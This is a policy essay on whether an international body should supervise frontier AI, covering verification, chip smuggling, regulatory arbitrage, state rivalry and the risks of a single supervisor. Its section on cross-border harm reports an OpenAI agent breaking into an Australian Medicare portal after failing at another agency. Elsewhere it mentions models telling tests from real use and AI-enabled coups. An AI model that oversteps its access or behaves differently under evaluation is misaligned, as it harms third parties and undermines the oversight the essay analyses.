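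In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A state that defeated one layer would still risk discovery through the others. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. A treaty that relied on those devices immediately would be premature.

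### What is harder to check

Sampling finds cheating only among chips that inspectors know about. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A new register would be missing chips on that scale, and 10,000 would be enough for the month-long run described above. The missing chips should matter less as they wear out and newer ones outperform them, but that takes years.

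It is also difficult to tell training from ordinary use. Traditional training requires many chips to exchange data constantly, whereas serving customers requires less communication. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues therefore considered chips that can exchange data quickly only with a fixed set of neighbours. A small set of these chips could serve customers but would be poorly suited to a large training run. Reinforcement learning is making the distinction less clear, because the model attempts huge numbers of tasks, and during those attempts the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers.

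Ideas and copied models leave even less physical evidence. A researcher can work out a more efficient training method on a small computer, so enforcing a ban on such research would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. A finished model with a trillion parameters of one byte each takes up one terabyte, which can fit on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors might confirm that a developer had deleted its copy of a model, but they could hardly prove that nobody had kept another.

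Honest inspectors with full access to a model could still get misleading test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. A supervisor could confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests on the right model and reported the true scores, yet know little about how the model would behave after release. A limit on computing power avoids this problem because inspectors can check it without judging the model's behaviour, but it restricts harmless models above the limit and misses dangerous ones below it.

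The table compares the main proposals by who would belong, whom the body would check and how it could respond to a violation.

| Design | Members | Whom or what it would check | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Artificial Intelligence Agency | Willing states first, with scientists, civil society and companies | No inspections proposed; supports common testing standards | None proposed |
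| US-led body | Leading governments, including China | No inspections proposed; develops safety benchmarks | None proposed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states, including China | No inspections announced | None announced |
| Huang's treaty body | States, with equal standing in the assembly | Compliance with binding standards for civilian AI | Binding decisions; details left to later protocols |
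| EU-led licensing body | States, industry, researchers and civil society | Access to frontier models through APIs | Loss of licensed access |
| Jurisdictional certification | States | National regulators | Loss of certificate, import bans and chip export bans |
| Treaty against superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chips, large training runs and some research | Action against the violator, with force as a last resort |

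## Why might national regulation not be enough?

A global body would take years to negotiate and would hardly be worth the effort if national regulators could do the same job. There are four arguments that they can't. Each has some truth, but several would more easily justify a treaty between two or three countries than a worldwide supervisor.

### Harm that crosses borders

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency before it succeeded at Medicare.

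OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. The damage was probably slight, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised it in a speech at the UN and with Altman. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

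The breach illustrates an argument for international rules:

- Premise 1: An AI system built in one country can do serious harm in another.
- Premise 2: The government of the harmed country has little authority over how a foreign developer tests and monitors its systems.
- Premise 3: The developer's own government has weaker reasons to protect foreigners than to protect its voters.
- Conclusion: If regulation is purely national, people will have too little protection from foreign AI.

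News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, which it found in a review of billions of past agent runs. It then waited at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Australian officials took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

Australia could shorten some of this delay by itself. Its government has proposed a legal duty to report rogue AI incidents, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026). OpenAI has customers in Australia, so a court there could fine it for failing to report. But the duty would have saved only about a month. To find the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely in America, where Australian inspectors have no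 right of entry.

The argument is stronger when a single failure could harm everyone. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each landowner builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall. Suppose 20 countries each have a 95 per cent chance of preventing an AI disaster, and their chances are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each country would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of success.

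But few countries host frontier developers, so an agreement among those few might be enough. Suppose the United States and China each have a 95 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, while 18 countries with less capable developers each have a 99.9 per cent chance. The chance that all 20 succeed is then 89 per cent. If the United States and China improved to 99 per cent, it would rise to 96 per cent. If instead the other 18 were certain to succeed, it would rise only to 90 per cent. Guterres made a similar point to the Security Council in November, Xinhua reported, saying that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

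This reply is convincing for now, at least for training frontier models, but it may become less so as training gets cheaper and more countries can do it. It is weaker for misuse of open-weight models, because someone can download a model in one country, remove its safeguards and use it against another country.

Stan Karanasios, a professor of information systems at the University of Queensland, thinks country-by-country laws are insufficient and wants a global body like those for aviation and nuclear energy. He argues that even an imperfect framework would be better than trusting AI companies. That is probably true, but it would be harder to show that such a framework is better than strict national laws in the few countries where the companies are based.

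### Companies that move to laxer countries

Even a government that wants strict rules might be afraid to adopt them:

- Premise 1: Strict rules cost developers money and time.
- Premise 2: Developers and investors can move to countries with laxer rules.
- Premise 3: Governments want to keep the jobs, tax revenue and influence that AI companies bring.
- Conclusion: Each government will choose laxer rules than it would if all governments acted together.

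There is little evidence that frontier developers relocate to escape safety rules. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but said within days that the company had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, but it was not moving its researchers to a place with laxer rules.

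Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It seems to have wanted easier access to American investors and technology rather than laxer safety rules. Leading American developers have stayed in San Francisco since California's SB 53 took effect, but that law requires little more than they were already doing.

Companies can move data centres abroad more easily than they can move researchers. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and electricity. Much of the investment went to neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing locations for data centres. A limit on computing power in one country could also push investment abroad.

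Statistics from older industries suggest that strict rules push some production abroad. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examines 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. It is less certain that AI development would move, because a frontier developer depends on a few thousand specialists who may not want to leave California.

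The lack of departures so far is only weak evidence that companies would stay under stricter rules, because no government has yet imposed a rule as expensive as a year's delay for every new model. The fear of losing companies can weaken rules even if none leave. Worries about competitiveness were part of the background when the EU postponed much of its AI Act.

A government can make its rules harder to escape by regulating what companies sell in its market, wherever they are based. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford argues that the EU can often influence companies worldwide because they want to reach European consumers. A company can move its headquarters to escape a rule about where it trains models, but it must still follow EU rules on what it sells if it wants access to a market of 450 million people. If building one safe model is cheaper than building two versions, the company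 may apply the European rule everywhere. This approach doesn't require a global body, but it works much better for a large market like the EU than for a small one like Barbados.

Ordinary product rules wouldn't have covered the agent that broke into Medicare, because OpenAI was using it internally. A government with a large market could still require companies to meet standards in their own laboratories before selling anything there. The EU does something similar with meat, which it imports only from approved slaughterhouses. But to inspect American laboratories, that government would need the US government to admit its inspectors, which is close to needing an international agreement.

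### States that race each other

Guterres warned on 16 September that voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if they are isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he feared a race to the bottom on safety amid geopolitical divisions. A state might care more than a company does about avoiding a disaster, but it might also be more afraid of losing:

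- Premise 1: A state that holds back while its rival goes ahead risks falling dangerously far behind.
- Premise 2: It will therefore hold back only if it can check that its rival is doing the same.
- Premise 3: A national regulator can't inspect a rival state's developers.
- Conclusion: National regulation can't stop a race between states.

The table illustrates how much difference checking can make. Its figures are invented and give the value of each outcome to one of two rival states.

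| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −20 |
| Race | 8 | 0 |

A state gains most if it and its rival both hold back, but it loses heavily if it holds back alone. In this example, the first outcome is worth 10 to the state and the second −20, while racing is worth 8 if the rival holds back and 0 if the rival races too. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 8*q*. Holding back is therefore better only if *q* is above about 91 per cent, and few governments trust a rival that much.

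If inspectors caught a cheating rival early enough to cut the loss from 20 to 5, holding back would be the better choice whenever *q* was above 71 per cent. The inspectors don't have to be perfect, as long as they discover cheating before the cheater has gained a decisive lead. But if racing alone were worth 15 instead of 8, the state would race however much it trusted its rival. An agreement would then need a penalty large enough to remove the advantage of racing alone, or inspections quick enough to prevent any state from gaining it.

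Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their summit in Washington in late September to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for handling AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

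The incident channel between the US and China could be useful even if the two governments never trust each other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese officials would have to guess whether the American government was behind it. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

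*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither Washington nor Beijing promised to slow anything down or to let the other inspect its developers. Through the channel, each side would learn about the other's accidents if the other chose to report them, but this wouldn't raise *q* much.

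States need assurances less than the argument implies. Since 2023 China has required many chatbots to pass a security assessment before public release, mainly because it wants to control political content. The American government shut down two of Anthropic's models while boasting of its lead over China. When governments think the danger is to themselves, they will evidently restrain their own companies without any promise from a rival. Better security against theft might even help a state stay ahead.

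Rivals can also check each other without a global body. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles in 1972, each relied mainly on its own satellites and other equipment, and promised not to interfere with the other's. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably also need inspectors or monitoring devices, but the two governments could provide these. The race is a good argument for this kind of verification, but a weaker one for an organisation with 193 members.

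### People who have no say

A bilateral treaty would do nothing for the principle behind the last argument, which is that people deserve a voice even in decisions that turn out well:

- Premise 1: People should have some say in decisions that could seriously harm them.
- Premise 2: Decisions about frontier AI could seriously harm people all over the world.
- Premise 3: National regulators answer only to their own governments and voters.
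- Conclusion: National regulation denies most of the people at risk a say that they ought to have.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that provides a real example for this argument. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They haven't named the affected algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

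Other countries got a rather confusing warning. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, it and two other federal bodies said jointly that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Britain's cybersecurity agency could confirm the discovery because the United States had briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A central bank in a country without such a briefing had to rely on the public statements.

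Even so, the companies had good reasons for secrecy. Security researchers who find a fault in a program normally tell its maker first and publish after it is repaired. But no single maker can repair a mathematical weakness. Everyone who uses the affected method has to replace it, which can take years, and publishing the details would help attackers throughout that time. People also didn't need the details to follow the most important advice, which was to switch to the American standards for post-quantum cryptography. These should resist attacks by quantum computers, and the companies said they don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

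Telling every government about the weaknesses would have been reckless. If each of 20 agencies had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the details within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 33 per cent, and with 193 agencies it would be 98 per cent. Hirshleifer's sea wall is therefore also an argument against a global body when its members would have to keep a secret. Some governments might also use the weaknesses themselves, which would be as damaging as a leak.

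The US government could also use the new weaknesses. There is a precedent from the 1970s, when IBM designed a widely used encryption standard to withstand a powerful method of attack that the public didn't yet know about. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, partly because disclosure would have weakened America's lead in cryptography. The secrecy protected users of the standard, who got a stronger product, but it also benefited the United States. No evidence suggests that American agencies are exploiting the new weaknesses, but foreign governments have no way to check.

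Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately in recent months, so a third could well do the same. According to their statement, laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. If secrecy fails, countries that haven't been briefed will be in the worst position, because they won't know which of their systems to replace first or how much time they have.

Governments could have a say without knowing the secret. They could agree in advance on who must hear about such a discovery, how soon, and what would justify a delay, and then let a small group of security agencies apply the rules. An independent reviewer could check afterwards whether any delay was justified. The procedure that the companies and the US government made up themselves in December may have been a good one, but nobody outside the United States had agreed to let them decide it.

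The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it goes too far. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that, taken literally, it would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. An American interest-rate rise can put people in Brazil out of work, yet few people think Brazilians should vote on it. Giving a government a seat on a global body also doesn't guarantee its people a say, since many governments don't hold free elections. A more modest principle would be that foreigners are owed a warning, a hearing and compensation for serious harm. A country could provide all of these through its own laws, so the argument for a global body depends on whether powerful countries will do so without being forced.

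### Unequal access

A government can hardly use a say in AI policy if it cannot test what companies tell it. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017. Most of them lead countries with no frontier developer and few AI chips. Mottley told the Bridgetown summit in November that small states often get no chance to give their views on the rules that affect them (allAfrica, 2026).

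Xinhua reported that the summit's participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Guterres has also proposed a global fund to help countries build their AI capacity.

If ten countries shared 1,000 Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million, or $3 million per country, before the cost of buildings, electricity and staff. At 16 chips per copy, the pool could run about 60 copies of an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, which is plenty for safety tests. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about ten months, so the countries couldn't seriously compete with OpenAI. The pool would also be little help with testing closed models.

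Local tests could find faults that American and Chinese regulators have little reason to look for. The UN's scientific panel reported in November that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. For example, a chatbot might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Haitian Creole.

But countries can share chips without a global supervisor. A regional development bank could buy them and let universities and regulators book time on them, without having power over any developer. Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian innovation minister, warned in September that access to technology will mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). A country with few AI engineers may do better to spend the first $3 million on training some than on buying a tenth of a data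 centre.

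## What could go wrong with a single global supervisor?

A global supervisor that could inspect developers and license their models would have a great deal of power, unlike a development bank that buys chips for a region. Critics fear that it would abuse its power, spread its mistakes worldwide, fall under the influence of companies or states, and move too slowly. They also doubt that the United States and China would join. Some remedies for one of these problems make another worse.

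### Nowhere else to go

A developer that lost its licence from a global body would have no other country to move to. By contrast, Anthropic could still sell Claude to other customers after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Manus could move from China to Singapore. A global body that controlled computing power could also leave a developer with nowhere to go, since nobody can train a large model without chips. Supporters might answer that this is the point, because a reckless developer couldn't escape, but a developer with a safe model would be just as stuck if the regulator were mistaken or hostile.

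In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. While the rules were in force, foreign companies sold strong encryption, which made the American restrictions harder to defend. If one rule had bound every country, there would have been no foreign products to cite against it.

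Control of AI could also become more dangerous than control of most technologies. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders might staff a government with AI systems loyal to them personally, that someone might build a secret loyalty into a widely used system, or that a small group might have sole access to the most capable AI. A supervisor that ran the world's only legal frontier project would have that sole access from the start, while one that only read test results would gain none of these powers.

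In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Davidson considered a related plan to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all the work that people do. They concluded, very tentatively, that the merger would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. The leaders of a single project could promise to share access and accept oversight, but they might break that promise once they were powerful enough. Competing developers have to offer access to keep their customers, and they have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct. This argument is about developers, so it counts against a global supervisor only if supervision leaves very few of them in business.

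In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally to limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They compare the result to the early 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If a supervisor allowed only a few models, a flaw in one could affect every product built on it. As training became cheaper, the supervisor would also have to watch smaller and smaller developers, so it would need more power to enforce the same limits.

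Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, regardless of which chatbot the customer used. Hospitals can use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour several regulators, ideally competing with each other, over one in charge of everything. They admit that governments have a poor record on resilience, because it requires many agencies to work together.

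Resilience is useful with or without a global supervisor, and a body that collected incident reports would help hospitals know what to prepare for. But some defences, such as replacing the cryptography in which OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses, could take years even if everyone started at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that open models and competing regulators might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, though they are more concerned about what people will do with AI.

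### Limited powers and expiry dates

The usual reply to fears about a global body's power is to give it a narrow mandate, divide its powers and set a date when they expire. A treaty could let the body inspect developers but leave licensing to national governments and penalties to a separate court. Jurisdictional certification already divides power this way, because the certifying body couldn't shut down a company. The fears apply much more to Bayer's licensing body, which could cut off access to a model without any government's help.

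The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a treaty that sets detailed limits on a far more powerful institution, an international project with a monopoly on building AGI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models the project on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that began in 1964 under interim terms. Under MacAskill's treaty, nine founding members, led by the United States, would each have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. They would make permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

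Each founder would also hold part of the model's encrypted parameters, which MacAskill suggests dividing with a mathematical method called secret sharing. To share a secret number so that any two countries can recover it, someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each country a different point on the line. Two countries can combine their points to find the line, but one country alone can't work out the number, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere. A more complicated curve could require six countries instead of two.

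These safeguards are weaker than they look. Someone has to put the parameters together to run the model, and half of the project's computing power would be on American territory. The United States would also have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

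MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that if AGI improved itself quickly enough, the first project to build it might become a world government in practice. They would want several governments in charge of the project, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

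Expiry dates are also hard to get right. If every member must vote to renew a supervisor, a country that wants to break the rules can shut it down by voting no. If the supervisor continues unless most members vote to close it, the expiry date hardly limits it.

### One rule, one error

Even a global body with honest officials and modest powers would make mistakes, and its mistakes would apply everywhere. Suppose five countries each have their own regulator, and each regulator has a 20 per cent chance of getting a rule wrong. If they decide independently, the chance that all five countries end up with the wrong rule is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If a single regulator with the same error rate decides for all five, both chances are 20 per cent.

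Separate regulators are better when people can see a mistake and correct it. Suppose five countries need a rule on AI tutors in schools, each regulator has a 20 per cent chance of choosing a bad one, and a country with a bad rule loses 10 units a year. The expected loss in the first year is 10 units either way, because a single regulator has a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 across all five countries, while on average one of five separate regulators will be wrong. But a country with a bad rule can see that pupils are learning more next door. If it changes the rule after two years, the total expected loss is 20. A global regulator has no neighbour to compare itself with, and if it takes ten years to notice its mistake, the total expected loss is 100.

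Separate regulators are worse than a single one when one failure harms everyone. If each regulator independently has a 20 per cent chance of approving a model that causes a worldwide disaster, having five regulators instead of one raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 67 per cent. A single supervisor should therefore probably set the rules for the most dangerous models, while separate regulators set those for AI school tutors.

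In practice regulators' mistakes are not independent, because they read the same research and may use the same tests. Suppose a flaw in a shared test misleads all five at once 10 per cent of the time, and each also makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its total error rate to 20 per cent.

| | One regulator | Five independent regulators | Five regulators with a shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
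| Chance that all countries are wrong | 20% | 0.03% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 20% | 67% | 50% |

When regulators share a test, they lose most of their protection against all making the same mistake. Almost every proposal for a global body includes common testing standards, but their supporters rarely mention this drawback.

Bank regulation is the closest real example. The Basel Accords are international standards for how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank typically needed $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans, $4 for mortgages, and as little as $1.60 for top-rated securities made from mortgages. Banks in many countries therefore had the same reason to buy the same securities, and they lost money together when American house prices fell. The law professor Roberta Romano argues in *For Diversity in the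 International Regulation of Financial Institutions* that harmonised rules can increase the risk to the whole financial system in this way. She would keep the Basel framework but give countries more room to experiment.

Canadian banks were also subject to the Basel rules, yet none failed in the crisis. Canada's regulator had added a stricter limit on how much banks could borrow. One country doesn't prove much, but it suggests that a common minimum that countries can exceed is safer than an identical rule.

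Countries could also accept each other's rules if these achieve the same result by different methods. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) calls this functional equivalence. For example, two countries might have very different procedures for challenging an AI system's decision, but both might correct mistakes. This approach suits everyday uses of AI, where officials can count the corrected mistakes. It is harder to apply to catastrophic risks, because officials can't tell from results which of two rules is weaker until one fails to prevent a disaster.

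### Capture by companies and states

Companies that wanted weaker rules would have to persuade only one organisation, and Stigler's theory of capture suggests they would spend heavily to do it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would be at greater risk of capture than the original, because large technology companies have strong commercial reasons to influence it.

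Splitting supervision among many small bodies doesn't necessarily help. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that powerful organisations can send people to every meeting, while smaller ones can't. If ten bodies each met four times a year and a trip cost $5,000, sending one person to every meeting would cost $200,000 a year. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it could be the whole budget of a campaign group in Nairobi.

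A state can gain influence by turning up prepared. Arnaud Taddei chairs the cybersecurity standards group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards. He complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese have planned and organised their participation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. This is hardly misconduct, since American companies could do the same. But the standards may well end up suiting the companies that take part.

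Voting rules can also favour powerful states. The most important decisions in the International Monetary Fund need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone. Giving every country one vote would instead favour small countries. Forethought calculates that about 100 of them would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States.

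The best reply to the fear that companies would capture a global supervisor is that they can capture national regulators too. A global body would help if it checked national regulators' work instead of replacing them. If a company had a 30 per cent chance of capturing its national regulator and an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing the global body, it would have a 9 per cent chance of capturing both. The real chance would be higher, because a government that protects a company at home will probably defend it abroad. Still, foreign auditors would have less reason than American officials to overlook a fault at an American developer.

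### Slow to build and hard to change

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues also compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while the 125 parties to the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. ChatGPT is four years old, so if AI talks took 91 months, nobody would still be using the systems that existed when they began.

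Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. They also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which strict rules deter countries from joining and rules that everyone can accept tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later withdrew.

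A global supervisor can also be hard to change once it is running. Suppose a treaty requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained at that limit with a twenty-seventh of the computation, and would not need a licence. Members could let the body's experts lower the limit without a new treaty, but this would give the experts power over developers that no legislature had approved, which is what critics of concentrated power fear.

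The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, offers a compromise. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds everyone without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. An AI treaty could allow quick votes on a computing threshold but require ratification before the body could regulate anything else.

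The alternative to a central body is a patchwork of separate institutions, which has its own problems. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Nobody had the authority to settle the conflict with climate policy, and it took almost three decades to agree on a solution. A patchwork also allows forum shopping, in which countries take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property away from a UN trade body where poor countries had more influence. Campaigners have used the same tactic for disarmament, for example by taking the issue of landmines to a new forum, where they won a ban.

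In 2024, the UN estimated that more than a hundred countries belonged to none of the seven main AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven belonged to all of them (Chesterman 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*).

Roberts and colleagues would nevertheless improve the existing bodies instead of building a central one, giving them common goals and better ways to share information, with expert guidance from the OECD as a stopgap. They point out that governments made little progress on a central climate regime before 2009 and then turned to action by many governments, cities and companies. This shows that decentralised cooperation is possible, but not that it works fast enough. Chesterman cites the same climate record as a warning, because action has remained difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus.

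Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be better than a patchwork of separate bodies, but a badly designed one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it could block better efforts for years. They suggest building in sunset clauses and regular renegotiation. They also want someone to monitor whether the existing bodies are filling the gaps.

### Do states have a right to refuse?

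The United States and China can refuse to join any supervisor, and the American government has already rejected the idea at the UN. Under the argument from sovereignty, they are also entitled to refuse. Americans can vote out a Congress that regulates AI badly, but they couldn't remove the head of a global agency, who would answer to a board of governments, some of which aren't accountable even to their own citizens.

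Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about national governments, which they say shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The belief that AI will soon be able to cause a catastrophe is one of these, so a worldwide limit on training would impose one side's opinion on everyone. But having no limit imposes an opinion too, because people who expect a catastrophe have to live with a risk that others chose to take.

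Sovereignty is a strong argument when a decision's effects stay within a country, as with a rule on whether teenagers may use chatbots, but it is much weaker when the danger crosses borders. The United States has itself relied on limits to another country's sovereignty. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington state. The American government complained, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. Australia could make a similar argument about AI agents, but the tribunal required serious harm and clear evidence, and the Medicare breach seems to have done little damage.

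Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that countries that buy their AI abroad would be exposed to decisions made elsewhere if they depended on American or Chinese companies. Joining a global supervisor might therefore give them more control over their own affairs, even though they would have to accept its rules.

A treaty formally respects sovereignty, because it binds only countries that ratify it. But a country that joined only to keep its access to AI chips has not consented very freely. Roberts and colleagues judge a body's legitimacy by whether it helps states and others coordinate for mutual benefit and whether it makes decisions democratically. A UN agency would have a broad mandate but might achieve little coordination if the leading AI powers ignored it, while a smaller coalition might coordinate well but would have less right to speak for countries outside it.

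### Starting without the United States and China

Even if the United States and China both joined, they might not obey. Suppose a secret training run is worth 15 units to a state that gets away with it and nothing to one that is caught. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of such runs, a penalty of more than 10 units makes cheating a loss on average. If they catch only 20 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 60. Few countries could impose that on the United States or China. If the supervisor referred violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, either country could veto any action against it. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their treaty because the two powers don't trust each other.

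Chesterman and Hall want a coalition to start without the two powers. They see the main conflict as one between governments and companies, because every state is struggling with technology that private firms control. That is partly true, but the American government has sided with its companies against global oversight, so this conflict is hard to separate from the one between governments.

The United States and China have most of the world's AI capabilities, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Suppose they were also responsible for 90 per cent of the danger. A coalition of all the other countries that halved the danger from its own members would reduce the total by 5 per cent. Getting American and Chinese developers to reduce their share by a tenth would reduce the total by 9 per cent. Such a coalition should therefore care more about influencing outsiders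 than about supervising its own members.

Countries can draw influence from the supply of chips as well as from access to customers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. MacAskill suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold supplies, though he admits that this seems unlikely today. The United States could retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American technology and several of these countries depend on American military protection. The threat would become more credible if their governments believed that AGI was close and that they would have no say in it.

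A coalition would also have rivals. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a G20 ministers' statement of 2 September as the start of an American answer to China's new organisation in Shanghai. China joined the G20 consensus too, but the statement dealt with matters such as pro-innovation policy and workforce development, so evidently both powers will sign an AI document that commits them to little.

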